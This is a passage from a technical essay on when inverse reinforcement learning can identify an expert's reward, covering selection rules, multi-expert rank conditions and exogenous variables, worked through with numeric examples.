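*What can be estimated?* (2019) describes the general form of such rules. An observer may have to make two separate choices. The first replaces data that no model produces with data that some model could have produced. The second picks one representative from each group of models that produce the same data, and a common choice is the model with the smallest norm, or overall size. The paper puts "solved" in quotation marks when it describes failures of identifiability treated in this way, and a short calculation shows why.

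In the two-state example with p = 1, the fitting rewards lie on the line y + x/2 = ln 3. The one with the smallest x² + y² is the point on the line nearest to the origin. At that point y = 2x, so 2.5x = ln 3, which gives x of about 0.44 and y of about 0.88. By this rule, the expert mildly likes being fit and likes running twice as much.

The smallest-norm reward is unique and stable. If the observer had recorded 76 per cent instead of 75, it would have moved only from (0.44, 0.88) to (0.46, 0.92). But it is wrong, since the expert's real reward is (2.20, 0). With p = 3/4, the smallest-norm reward gives log-odds of 0.88 + 0.44/4, or 0.99, which predicts that the expert will aim at A 72.9 per cent of the time. The expert actually does so 63.4 per cent of the time. The predicted fall from the original 75 per cent is about 2 percentage points, while the real fall is more than 11. Watching the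 expert for another ten years in the first environment would only make the observer more confident in the wrong prediction.

Even the constant, which never affects behaviour, can affect the answer a rule like this gives. x² + y² is the sum of the squares of the four rewards after subtracting their average. If the observer instead fixes the constant by setting r(B, aim B) to zero, as in the last section's table, and then minimises the sum of squares, the answer becomes (0, 1.10), which describes someone who runs purely for pleasure. Two observers with the same data can therefore reach different conclusions about what the expert wants just because they fixed the constant differently.

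### Priors

Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, starts from a prior, a probability distribution over rewards that represents what the observer believes before seeing the data. The observer then uses the data to update these probabilities. But all points on the line y + x/2 = ln 3 make the data equally likely, so the observer can learn from the data only that the reward is on the line. The relative probabilities of points on the line depend entirely on the prior.

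Suppose the observer starts out believing that x and y are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After an unlimited record of the expert's choices, the most probable reward is (0.44, 0.88), the smallest-norm reward consistent with those choices. Even with this unlimited record, the standard deviation of x falls only from 1 to 0.89. For the environment with p = 3/4, a 95 per cent interval for how often the expert will aim at A is about 63 to 81 per cent, with the true value right at its lower edge.

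I think the main advantage of the Bayesian approach here is that reporting the whole distribution shows how little the data have settled, while reporting only the most probable reward does not. But the width of the interval also depends on the prior. With a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the observer would have been confident in a wrong answer.

Some rules that don't look Bayesian also contain a prior. The maximum-margin rule from *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds up how far the observed action beats the next best one in each state, then subtracts a penalty for large rewards. According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir showed that this rule picks the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which favours rewards that are zero in most states. That prior may be sensible for a robot that has to reach one target, but it is still a belief about the reward that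 the observed actions don't supply.

For the strict car owner, a wide margin is a bad guide to the true reward. The owner's behaviour puts only an upper limit on the reward for driving a worn car, and lowering that reward widens the margin. A version of the rule with rewards for actions will therefore set this reward as low as the observer's bounds allow, unless the penalty is strong enough to prevent it. The observer would conclude that the owner hates driving worn cars, although the true reward for a month of it is 2. Rawat and Rust report another objection, from Ziebart and colleagues (2010), that the rule assumes the demonstration is clearly better than every alternative, while real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor.

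Amin and Singh tried the maximum-margin rule on simulated agents in mazes of 10 by 10 squares. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. They applied the rule to one maze at a time, using more than a thousand combinations of maze and penalty, and kept the best result. Even then, the error on the worst square was more than 5. The best result also overstates how well the rule works, because picking it required knowing the true rewards.

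### What maximum entropy chooses

Maximum entropy is often listed with these rules, but it mainly deals with a different ambiguity. In the version by Ziebart and colleagues, the observer starts from discounted totals of certain features of the expert's behaviour, such as time spent in A and moves aimed at A. Many policies would produce the same totals. The method chooses the most random of these policies, because any other choice would assume something the data don't support.

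This gives one policy, but not necessarily one reward. The method also produces a weight for each feature, and these weights serve as the reward. In the two-state example with p = 1, the expert is in A exactly when its previous move was aimed at A, apart from the starting state, so the total for time spent in A adds no information to the total for moves aimed at A. Weights of (2.20, 0), (0, 1.10) and (0.44, 0.88) all lie on the same line as before and lead to the same most random policy. The pair a computer program returns depends on something else, such as a penalty or where the search began.

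### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists usually deal with the ambiguity by normalisation. They choose a reference action in each state and treat its reward as known, often as zero. Kang's example is Rust's well-known study of when to replace bus engines, where replacement is the reference action and its cost is part of the model from the start. Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that normalisation identifies all the other rewards.

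The proof is short. If the reference action a* has reward zero, the formula for the reward in the last section becomes

V(s) = γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a*) V(s′) − λ log π(a*|s)

Each state has one such equation and one unknown, V(s), and because γ is below 1 the equations have exactly one solution. Once the observer has V, the same formula gives the reward of every other action.

This works for the car owner because a service costs 1 whether the car is sound or worn, so setting its reward to zero in both states adds 1 to every reward. The observer gets 6 for driving a sound car and 3 for driving a worn one, where the true values are 5 and 2, and every difference between rewards is correct.

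This approach gives the wrong answer for the runner. Suppose the observer chooses "aim at B" as the reference action and sets its reward to zero in both states. The true reward for aiming at B is x in state A and 0 in state B, so the observer has assumed that x is zero. The observer then infers (0, 1.10), which describes someone who runs for pleasure. Choosing "aim at A" as the reference action leads to the same mistake. To choose the reference values correctly, the observer would already have to know x, which is what they wanted to find out.

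Kang calls fixing the reward of a reference action "a *normalization*, not a restriction". Rawat and Rust call the same assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong value still fits the behaviour perfectly and may give wrong predictions for a changed environment. Kang is right that the assumption excludes no behaviour, since every policy that gives each action some probability has one reward that satisfies it. But I side with Rawat and Rust, because the assumption fixes |S| numbers and only one of them is the harmless constant. The other |S| − 1 are assumptions about the expert that may be false.

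Van der Laan and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the observer fixes a weighted average of the rewards in each state. They point out that this average can come from other data, such as a record of actual rewards for actions taken under a known policy. If this measurement is accurate, the resulting reward is the true one. The mathematics is the same as with an arbitrary zero, so an observer cannot tell from the calculation alone that their zero is wrong.

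### When any fitting reward will do

Users of these rules often don't need the true reward. To imitate an entropy-regularised expert in the same environment, they can use any reward that fits the expert's behaviour. Abbeel and Ng showed in 2004 that, when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, matching the expert's discounted feature totals is enough for imitation, even though it doesn't determine the weights. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues applied a maximum-entropy method to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the routes they had kept back for testing. Such predictions can be accurate even with a wrong account of why drivers prefer certain roads, as long as the roads stay the same.

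Van der Laan and colleagues prove that, in the original environment, any reward that fits an entropy-regularised expert gives the right difference in value between any two policies, including policies the expert never follows. Potential shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so it cancels in the comparison. For example, suppose someone starts in state B with p = 1, can always aim at A or always aim at B, and discounts by half at each step. For the person who runs to be fit, always aiming at A brings 2.20 at every step after the first, for a discounted total of 2.20. For the person who runs for pleasure, it brings 1.10 at every step from the first, which gives the same total. The smallest-norm reward also gives 2.20, and always aiming at B has a value of zero in all three cases.

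This generally fails when the transition probabilities or the discount factor change. The smallest-norm rule summarised the runner well at p = 1 but predicted the same runner poorly at p = 3/4. Whether a selection rule is good enough therefore depends on where the observer means to use the reward, and can't be judged from how well the reward fits the expert's behaviour.

The table shows how a problem can be identifiable or stable without being both. Here, a problem is stable if small errors in the data lead to small errors in the answer.

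| | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable up to a constant | Two experts in environments that differ enough, or one expert and a reference action whose reward the observer really knows. More data bring the answer close to the truth. | Two experts in environments that are almost the same. More data help, but the observer may need a huge amount. |
| Not identifiable | One expert and a rule such as the smallest x² + y². More data bring the answer close to the reward that the rule favours, which may be wrong. | Two experts in the same environment, when the observer has estimated each one's transition probabilities separately. The answer depends on the errors, however small they become. |

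## When do two experts in different environments settle the reward?

Potential shaping that leaves behaviour unchanged in one environment usually changes it in another. An observer can therefore often recover the reward from two experts who share it but act in different environments.

In the two-state example, the expert with p = 1 aims at A 75 per cent of the time. Call the log-odds of this expert's choices L₁. They are ln 3, or about 1.10, and the observer knows only that y + x/2 = L₁. A second expert with the same reward but p = 3/4 aims at A 63.4 per cent of the time. The log-odds L₂ are then about 0.55, and the second equation is y + x/4 = L₂. Subtracting it from the first gives

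x = 4(L₁ − L₂) = 2 ln 3

y = L₁ − x/2 = 0

The expert runs only to be fit. With p = 3/4, someone who hated running but badly wanted to be fit would have dropped from 75 per cent to 50 per cent. Each expert's behaviour alone narrows the reward to a line in the (x, y) plane, and the two lines cross at the true reward.

Two strict experts would reveal only that y + x/2 and y + x/4 are not negative.

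This calculation assumed that x and y describe the whole reward. In general, even a problem this small has four separate rewards, and the observer may not know of any pattern in them.

### Eliminating the reward

Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues gives the reward in terms of an expert's policy and value function. With two experts who share a reward and a known temperature, we can write the same r(s,a) twice:

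r(s,a) = λ log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γ₁ Σₛ′ T₁(s′|s,a) V₁(s′)

r(s,a) = λ log π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − γ₂ Σₛ′ T₂(s′|s,a) V₂(s′)

The subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the two experts. Each has their own policy, value function, transition probabilities and discount factor. Subtracting one line from the other removes the reward:

[V₁(s) − γ₁ Σₛ′ T₁(s′|s,a) V₁(s′)] − [V₂(s) − γ₂ Σₛ′ T₂(s′|s,a) V₂(s′)] = λ log [π₂(a|s) / π₁(a|s)]

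The observer knows everything on the right, and the only unknowns on the left are the values, which appear linearly. Each state-action pair gives one equation, so there are |A||S| equations in 2|S| unknowns, one per state for each expert. If the equations determine V₁, substituting it into the first line gives the reward.

For the two runners there are four equations and four unknowns. The right side is log(0.634/0.75), or −0.168, for aiming at A, and log(0.366/0.25), or 0.381, for aiming at B, whichever state the expert is in. Comparing states A and B for the same action shows that V(A) − V(B) is the same for both experts. Call this gap D. Then comparing the two actions in the same state gives

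D/2 − D/4 = 0.381 + 0.168 = 0.549

so D is 2.20. The formula for the reward now gives 2.20 for either action in A and 0 for either action in B, up to a constant. The observer gets the same answer as before, but this time without assuming that x and y are the only ingredients.

We need to know how many of the equations are independent, as well as how many there are, because some may follow from others. Counting alone suggests that two actions are always enough, since |A||S| then equals 2|S|.

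### Value-distinguishing environments

Suppose that two different pairs of value functions solve the equations. If we subtract one pair from the other, the policies drop out, and we are left with two functions w₁ and w₂ such that

w₁(s) − γ₁ Σₛ′ T₁(s′|s,a) w₁(s′) = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σₛ′ T₂(s′|s,a) w₂(s′), for every state s and action a

According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), identification fails if a potential-shaping term in the first environment and another in the second can change the reward in exactly the same way. Neither expert would behave differently after such a change, so the observer couldn't detect it.

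Constant functions always satisfy the equation if we choose the two constants to match. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if the equation holds only when at least one of the two functions is constant. They prove in Theorem 2 that if two entropy-regularised experts act in such a pair, the reward that fits both of them "either does not exist, or is identified up to addition of a constant".

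The proof uses the standard fact that any two solutions of a set of linear equations differ by a solution of the same equations with zero on the right-hand side. In a value-distinguishing pair, that difference can only be a constant, so V₁ is known up to a constant, and so is the reward.

The condition depends on the environments but not the policies, so an observer can work out whether two environments would reveal the reward before watching anyone in them. But it is awkward to check directly because it covers every possible pair of functions, and Cao and colleagues did not check it in their own simulation.

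### The rank condition

Rolland and colleagues replaced the definition with a test that a computer can run in a moment. Let T₁(a) be the matrix of transition probabilities when the first expert takes action a in every state, and T₂(a) the same for the second expert. Stack the coefficients of the equations into one large matrix:

| Rows for | Columns for V₁ | Columns for V₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Action a₁ | I − γ₁T₁(a₁) | I − γ₂T₂(a₁) |
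| Action a₂ | I − γ₁T₁(a₂) | I − γ₂T₂(a₂) |
| … and so on for every action | … | … |

(The second block should have a minus sign, but this makes no difference to the test.) The matrix has |A||S| rows and 2|S| columns. Its rank is the number of independent columns, which is also the number of independent equations. Theorem 3 of Rolland and colleagues states that two entropy-regularised experts identify their shared reward up to a constant if and only if

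rank = 2|S| − 1

The rank can never reach 2|S|, because adding a constant c to every reward changes neither policy. It raises the first expert's values by c/(1 − γ₁) and the second's by c/(1 − γ₂). This shift corresponds to a combination of the matrix's columns that is always zero, since each row of a transition matrix sums to one. A rank of 2|S| − 1 means that this is the only such combination.

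The condition is also necessary. If the rank is lower, another pair of functions, w₁ and w₂, solves the equations with zero on the right. Adding w₁ to the first expert's values and w₂ to the second's gives the same new reward in both environments, and by Theorem 1 both experts' policies are still optimal for it. The new reward differs from the old one by more than a constant, because a potential that raised every reward by the same c would have to equal c/(1 − γ₁) in every state, which is the harmless case we already have. So if the test fails, neither more data from these two environments nor a better algorithm can settle the reward.

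Rolland and colleagues also proved that the rank condition is equivalent to the value-distinguishing condition. Cao and colleagues require only that one of the two functions be constant, but the equation then implies that the other is constant too.

For the two runners, the matrix looks like this after multiplying every entry by 8 to clear the fractions:

| State and action | V₁(A) | V₁(B) | V₂(A) | V₂(B) |
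|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, aim at A | 4 | 0 | 5 | −1 |
| B, aim at A | −4 | 8 | −3 | 7 |
| A, aim at B | 8 | −4 | 7 | −3 |
| B, aim at B | 0 | 4 | −1 | 5 |

In every row, the first two entries add up to 4, and so do the last two. The four columns are therefore linearly dependent, and this dependence corresponds to the constant. No linear combination of the first two columns gives the third, so the first three columns are independent. The rank is 3, which equals 2 × 2 − 1, so the reward is identifiable up to a constant.

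### The equations left over

The four equations have rank 3 because, in the table, the first row minus the second equals the third minus the fourth. The right sides of the equations must follow the same pattern, or there is no solution. In terms of behaviour, the difference between an expert's log-odds of aiming at A in state A and in state B must be the same for both experts. For the runners both differences are zero, so they meet this condition.

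When the rank condition holds, |A||S| − 2|S| + 1 equations are left over to check whether the experts share a reward. With 18 states and 5 actions, that makes 55. A single entropy-regularised expert can never contradict the model, but two can in many ways, so the observer may notice if they don't share a reward. Passing the checks doesn't prove that they do, and with finite records a small failure may be due to chance.

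### Environments that differ but add nothing

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the rank condition in geometric terms. The shaping terms available in one environment form an |S|-dimensional linear space. One expert determines the reward only up to adding a term from this space, and a second expert in a different environment narrows the ambiguity to terms that lie in both environments' spaces. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the only terms in both spaces are constants. In the two-state example, this requires the lines in the (x, y) plane to cross.

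Two environments can look quite different and still give parallel lines. Take the runner with p = 3/4 and γ = 1/2, whose fitness tomorrow depends only on today's choice. Compare a world in which fitness lasts, so that the chance of being fit tomorrow also depends on being fit today:

| | Aim at A (run) | Aim at B (rest) |
|---|---|---|
| p = 3/4, fit or unfit today | 75% | 25% |
| Lasting fitness, fit today | 100% | 60% |
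| Lasting fitness, unfit today | 60% | 20% |

A run now raises the chance of being fit tomorrow by 40 percentage points instead of 50. But the value of being fit rises from x to 1.25x, because a fit person is also more likely to be fit on later days. The log-odds are y + 1/2 × 0.4 × 1.25x, which is y + x/4 again, so for any x and y, a person runs equally often in both worlds. The stacked matrix for this pair has rank 2 instead of 3, and an observer would learn nothing new about the reward from the second world, however much data they collected there.

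In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) built sets of ten environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions, in which a reward learned in one environment transfers perfectly to the others. On these sets, methods that used expert demonstrations from several environments did about as well as methods that used only one. Using several helped only when the environments differed in what they revealed about the reward.

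It is hard to judge by eye whether two environments differ in this way, so a computable test is useful. But the test only gives a yes or no answer, and inferring the reward from a pair that barely passes may take an impractical amount of data.

### Two discount factors

The experts can also differ in patience. Suppose both runners have p = 1, but one has the discount factor γ₁ = 1/2 and the other γ₂ = 1/4. The log-odds are y + γ₁x and y + γ₂x, so

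x = (L₁ − L₂)/(γ₁ − γ₂)

The less patient runner cares half as much about being fit tomorrow, and so runs 63.4 per cent of the time, the same as the runner with p = 3/4. The formula gives 0.549/0.25, or 2.20, as before.

Perhaps the easiest way to see how a second expert separates the two parts of Q is to imagine an expert who doesn't care about the future. They would choose by immediate reward alone, so their log-odds would be y. Any difference in a more patient expert's choices would have to come from the value of later states.

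Varying only the discount factor doesn't always work. If p = 1/2, the runner is equally likely to become fit or unfit, whatever they do. The log-odds are then y at every discount factor, so two runners who differ only in patience behave identically. The observer can learn whether they enjoy running, but not whether they want to be fit.

Corollary 5 of Rolland and colleagues gives the exact condition. When the transition probabilities are the same for both experts and only the discount factors differ, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix of differences

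T(a₁) − T(a₂), T(a₁) − T(a₃), …, one for each remaining action

has rank |S| − 1. To see where this comes from, we can rearrange the equation for w₁ and w₂ as

w₁ − w₂ = T(a)(γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂), for every action a

The left side doesn't depend on the action, so the right side can't either. Let u = γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂. The expected value of u at the next step must then be the same whichever action the expert takes. If the matrix of differences has rank |S| − 1, only a constant u has this property, so w₁ and w₂ are constant too. If a non-constant u also has it, we can solve for w₁ and w₂ and get a second reward that fits both experts.

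In plainer terms, however we score the states, the agent's actions must sometimes affect the expected score at the next step, unless all states have the same score. With p = 1/2, the actions never affect it, whatever scores we give A and B, so the condition fails. For any other p, the matrix of differences has rank 1, which is |S| − 1, and two discount factors are enough.

The condition doesn't depend on the values of the two discount factors. In a given environment, the pair 0.95 and 0.25 meets it exactly when the pair 0.95 and 0.94 does, although the second pair would need far more data.

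An environment that fails this test can still be very useful when combined with another. If one runner has p = 1/2 and another has p = 1, the observer learns y from the first and y + x/2 from the second, so they can work out both x and y. But changing the transition probabilities and the discount factor together can undo the benefit of changing either one alone. A runner with p = 7/8 and γ = 2/3 has log-odds of y + x/2, the same as the runner with p = 1 and γ = 1/2. The runner with p = 7/8 has less control over their fitness but cares more about the future, and the two differences cancel.

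Two discount factors do suffice in the linear-quadratic problem of Cao and colleagues, where the state and action are real numbers and the reward is quadratic. Apart from the constant, one expert leaves two numbers free. One moves the reward's three second-order coefficients along a line, and the other moves its two first-order coefficients along another line. Changing the discount factor changes the direction of both lines, so the corresponding lines from two experts can meet in only one point. This requires the action to shift the average next state. Otherwise, the line for the first-order coefficients has the same direction at every discount factor, and the problem is the same as with p = 1/2.

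### When the discount factors are unknown

All of this assumes that the observer knows each expert's discount factor. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) drops that assumption. Using only two experts in a small test problem, the researchers tried pairs of discount factors in steps of 0.01. Each pair gave exactly one reward (up to a constant) that reproduced both policies, but about 40 per cent of those rewards did badly on new tasks. When the researchers used all their experts, only the true discount factors gave a reward that fitted, both in this problem and in the others they designed.

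Suppose the observer wrongly believes that the less patient runner has a discount factor of 0 instead of 1/4. The formula gives x = 1.10 and y = 0.55, so the observer concludes that both runners enjoy running for its own sake. This reward is unique and fits both runners perfectly, but it's wrong. It predicts that a runner with p = 3/4 and γ = 1/2 will run 69.5 per cent of the time, while the true figure is 63.4 per cent.

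In this example, more runners of unknown patience wouldn't help, because each adds one observation and one unknown. In larger problems, each expert adds many choice probabilities but only one unknown discount factor, so extra experts can provide enough checks to expose a wrong guess.

### Three or more experts

With three experts, we can compare the first with each of the other two, which gives 2|A||S| equations in 3|S| unknown values. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the larger matrix has rank 3|S| − 1 (Rolland and colleagues, Corollary 4). One dimension remains undetermined for the same reason as before, and the pattern continues for any number of experts.

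Three experts can settle the reward even when no two of them can. Suppose the runner is also a student, who chooses each day whether to train and whether to study. The next day the runner is either fit or unfit, and either prepared or unprepared. There are then four states and four actions, and the discount factor is the same in all three environments. In the first environment, both choices always have the intended result. In the second, the choice about training has the intended result only three times in four. In the third, the same is true of the choice about studying.

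- The first and second environments differ only in training, so they can't show whether the student wants to be prepared or just likes studying.
- The first and third differ only in studying, so they can't show whether the student wants to be fit or just likes training.
- The second and third differ in both, but a less obvious ambiguity remains. The student might want fitness and preparation to go together, having both or neither, or might just like to do both activities or neither on a given day. Someone who makes matching choices ends up in a matching state three times in four in either environment, so the observer can't distinguish these motives.

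Each pair of environments gives a matrix of rank 6, one short of the required 7. All three together give a matrix of rank 11, which is the required rank. Comparing the first environment with the second settles the questions about fitness and matching, and comparing the first with the third settles the question about preparation.

Testing experts two at a time can therefore make the reward seem less identifiable than it is. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend their guarantee for estimated rewards to more than two experts by using the pair whose environments differ most in the relevant sense, but they warn that the result may be loose. For the student, it would give no guarantee because no pair of experts settles the reward.

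Villin and colleagues describe what environments reveal about the reward instead of what they hide. Each environment reveals certain directions in which the reward could vary, and a set of environments reveals all the combinations of those directions. Their framework covers tasks of a fixed length. Unlike the earlier results, it doesn't need every expert to visit every state, because they count rewards in unreachable situations as part of what an environment hides.

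The same reasoning should carry over to continuous states and actions, where the matrix no longer has a finite size. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) show that each expert determines the reward only up to potential shaping and changes in situations that the expert never reaches. When several experts share a reward, the only ambiguity left is the part common to all of them. Checking for this overlap is harder than calculating a rank, though, and it may be impossible to distinguish a small overlap from none numerically.

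### The simulations

Cao and colleagues added a second expert to the simulation in which one expert had not been enough to identify the reward. The new expert's discount factor was 0.25 instead of 0.95, and the rest of the problem was unchanged. The optimiser now searched for one set of rewards and two sets of state values that reproduced both policies.

With two experts, the method found the true rewards, up to a constant, from every starting point. Some error remained, which Cao and colleagues attributed to the optimiser, but it was about ten times smaller than with one expert. The fit to the policies was worse, with errors of around one thousandth instead of one ten-thousandth. Choosing between the two runs by how well they reproduced the observed behaviour would therefore have favoured the one with the wrong reward.

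Counting the unknowns and observations explains the change. With one expert, there were 60 unknown numbers and only 40 independent observed ones. The second expert added 10 unknown state values and 40 observed numbers, bringing the totals to 70 unknown and 80 observed. But this was a single random problem, and Cao and colleagues didn't check that the environments were value-distinguishing, so they didn't connect its success to their theorem.

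Rolland and colleagues checked the rank condition on similar problems. They generated random transition matrices with 18 states and 5 actions from 100 random seeds, and the rank was always 35, which equals the 2 × 18 − 1 that the theorem requires.

The experiment supports the remark by Cao and colleagues that two environments are typically enough, but only for environments drawn at random. There are 90 equations for 36 unknown values, and with random coefficients it is very unlikely for enough of them to be redundant for the test to fail. Real environments are more structured. Most actions lead to only a few states, and some things, such as the weather, change in the same way whatever the agent does. If an environment includes things the agent can't affect, the test fails however many experts there are.

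A second experiment used a more structured problem, a 10 × 10 grid in which the agent can move up, down, left or right. The agent moves to a randomly chosen neighbouring cell with probability α, and otherwise moves as intended. One expert had α = 0.4 and the other had α = 0.2, and both had a discount factor of 0.9. The rank condition held, and Rolland and colleagues recovered the reward up to a constant, even though it depended on the action as well as the cell. They also did so when they kept α fixed and varied the discount factor.

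The result depends on what happens at the edge of the grid, which one could easily miss without running the test. An agent that tries to walk off the edge stays where it is. Suppose the edges wrapped round instead, so that an agent leaving on the right came back on the left. If we coloured the cells like a chessboard, every move would then lead to a cell of the other colour. An extra reward for being on black would therefore not affect anyone's choices, and changing α or the discount factor would not reveal it. In the actual grid, the agent can stay on the same colour by walking into the edge, and this is enough to make the reward identifiable.

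### One person in two environments

The two experts in the theory can be the same person, since it requires only two policies that optimize the same reward. Rolland and colleagues suggest observing a single expert who adapts as the environment changes over time. They think this would be of particular interest in economics and finance, where conditions constantly change.

Suppose the car owner from the first section is entropy-regularised, and the observer has a long record from before and after the garage got worse. That change made the owner's old habits a poor guide to their later behaviour, but it also lets the observer infer the owner's rewards. The two environments differ only in how often a service restores a worn car, which is enough for the matrix to have rank 3, so the record identifies all four rewards up to a constant.

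Using one person makes the assumption of a shared reward much more plausible. Two runners may well differ in how much they enjoy running, and that, rather than their environments, could explain a difference between their records. But the same person can also change, especially if the observer has to wait years for the environment to change.

The person also has to adapt fully and treat the new environment as permanent. Just after the garage gets worse, the owner may not know it and may still be choosing according to the old transition probabilities. If the owner expects the garage to improve again soon, the value of a worn car depends on when the improvement comes, and the equations for two separate environments don't describe the owner's choices.

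Varying one person's discount factor is harder, since people can't change how patient they are on request. An experimenter could get a similar effect by having the task end at random after any round, with a higher chance of ending in some sessions than in others. Later rewards then count for less because the task may end before they arrive.

Someone teaching a machine could provide the variety on purpose. Larian, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, point out that demonstrations in one environment mix information about the reward with the structure of that environment. They developed a method for choosing what to teach across several environments, using demonstrations and other kinds of feedback. With the same amount of feedback, the machine lost much less reward in environments it hadn't seen than when the teaching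 was spread uniformly.

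## Which parts of a reward stay hidden however many experts are watched?

A runner may love sunny days, but running doesn't bring out the sun, so this preference has no effect on how often they run. Rolland and colleagues prove a general version of this in Corollary 6. If the state includes an exogenous variable, such as the weather, whose next value depends only on its present value, then no number of experts identifies the reward up to a constant. This holds even if the variable influences everything else in the state and behaves differently in each expert's environment.

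### How a liking for sunshine disappears

Let z be today's weather, and suppose that every action on a day with weather z pays an extra g(z). Let Gᵢ(z) be the discounted total of these extras that expert i can expect from today onward:

Gᵢ(z) = g(z) + γᵢ Σ_z′ Pᵢ(z′|z) Gᵢ(z′)

Here Pᵢ gives the probabilities of tomorrow's weather where expert i lives. This equation always has exactly one solution. The expert's actions don't affect the weather, so adding g to the reward raises V and every Q by the same Gᵢ(z) and, like adding a constant, leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged. Experts in different climates have different Gᵢ, but the same g can be added to all their rewards without changing what any of them does.

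Suppose that a sunny day is worth an extra 10 to both runners in the two-state example. The runner with p = 1 lives where tomorrow's weather matches today's nine times in ten, so a sunny morning raises their expected total by 10/(1 − 0.5 × 0.8), or 16.7. The runner with p = 3/4 lives where tomorrow's weather is a coin toss, so the increase is only 10. The first still runs 75 per cent of the time and the second 63.4 per cent, whatever the weather, and these rates would be the same if both runners disliked sunny days. Watching a third runner in another climate wouldn't reveal anything about g either.

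A reward term disappears in this way only if it depends on nothing but the weather. Someone who enjoys running more in the sun will run more often on sunny days, which an observer can see.

If the weather takes K values, the observer can't determine the K numbers g(z). Adding the same constant to all of them is harmless, which leaves K − 1 unknowns that may matter. For example, in a grid where wind pushes the agent, Rolland and colleagues found that additional experts narrowed down the reward but never identified it.

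The variable must be independent of the rest of the state as well as of the actions. Suppose friends are more likely to invite the runner to a race tomorrow if the runner is fit today. No action affects tomorrow's invitation directly, but today's run affects fitness, which affects later invitations. A liking for invitations would therefore affect how often the runner trains. Variables that influence only one another, such as wind and rain, can count together as one exogenous variable.

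Such variables are common. Rolland and colleagues mention customer demand, wildfires and stock market fluctuations. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (Maran, Salaorni and Restelli, 2026) describes many practical systems in which actions directly influence only some state variables, while the others account for most of the randomness.

In *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018) consider a controller for a mobile phone network whose reward depends heavily on how many customers are making calls, which the controller cannot affect. They prove that if the reward is the sum of an exogenous part like this and the rest, the value function splits in the same way, and any policy that is best for the rest is best overall. The controller can therefore ignore the exogenous part and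 often learn faster, but someone inferring its reward from its behaviour could not recover that part.

### When the hidden term starts to matter

As long as the variable stays beyond anyone's control, a wrong g can't lead to wrong predictions of behaviour. Even if the climate changes and the runner becomes more patient, an observer who has the rest of the reward right will still correctly predict how often the runner runs.

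*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows that predicting people's behaviour after a change is necessary, but not sufficient, for working out how the change affects their welfare. If the climate became sunnier, an observer who didn't know g couldn't tell whether the runner was better off.

The hidden term can also affect behaviour if an agent that controls the variable uses the learned reward. Corollary 6 doesn't cover this case, but the danger follows from it. Suppose a machine acts on the runner's behalf, with γ = 1/2, and can either leave tomorrow's weather to a coin toss or give up 1 unit of reward today to choose it. With the true g of 10 for sunshine, guaranteed sun is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5 more than a coin toss, so the machine should choose sun. If the inferred g is 0, the machine will leave the weather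 to chance, and if it is −10, the machine will choose rain. All three rewards fit every runner's record perfectly, so the machine's choice depends on how the inference method happened to fill in g.

A separate theorem by Rolland and colleagues supports this inference. If an expert in a new environment would reveal more about the reward, some reward that fits all the earlier experts leads to suboptimal behaviour there. For example, an expert who controlled the weather would reveal their liking for sunshine. Similarly, Villin and colleagues prove a guarantee for environments outside the observer's set, but it includes an error that no further demonstrations can remove.

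One remedy is therefore to watch someone who has at least a little control. A runner who pays for a winter holiday in the sun reveals something about g. Another remedy is to ask people, as economists do for what they call non-use values, such as what a forest is worth to someone who will never visit it. According to Resources' *How People Value What Nature Provides*, these values don't show in market transactions or other observable choices, so researchers use surveys.

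Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that such questions could, in principle, determine the reward of everything that can happen. The proof assumes that a person compares every pair of possible short stretches of experience, including single steps and empty ones, and makes mistakes more often when the two are close in value. It also assumes unlimited answers and a known pattern of mistakes. The runner would only need to compare a sunny day with a rainy one that was otherwise the same. But the result depends heavily on the assumed pattern of mistakes, and people's answers may not follow it.

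### States that no expert reaches

Adding experts also doesn't help identify the reward in places that none of them can reach, such as a room locked in every observed environment. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) notes that the reward there can take any value, whatever the rewards are elsewhere.

If the door is unlocked, an entropy-regularised expert will eventually enter the room, and the observer will see what it does there. A strict expert may never enter, but the observer can then infer that the rewards inside aren't high enough to make entering the better choice.

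The rank condition doesn't detect unreached states, because it assumes the observer knows what each expert would do in every state. Two environments can satisfy the condition even if neither expert ever enters the room. A third expert who has a key would help, so this part of the reward is hidden only while the observer watches experts who can't get in. Skalse and colleagues warn that without such an expert, no guarantee is possible when the learned reward is used in an environment with very different reachable states. The inferred reward there will depend mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in biases.

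Other people's behaviour can sometimes supply the missing information, even if their rewards are different. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a planner who wants to know how commuters will re-route if a train line closes. Each commuter uses only a small part of the network. The method assumes that everyone's log-odds are mixtures of a few shared patterns. It learns a commuter's mixture from the places they go, and the patterns elsewhere from other commuters.

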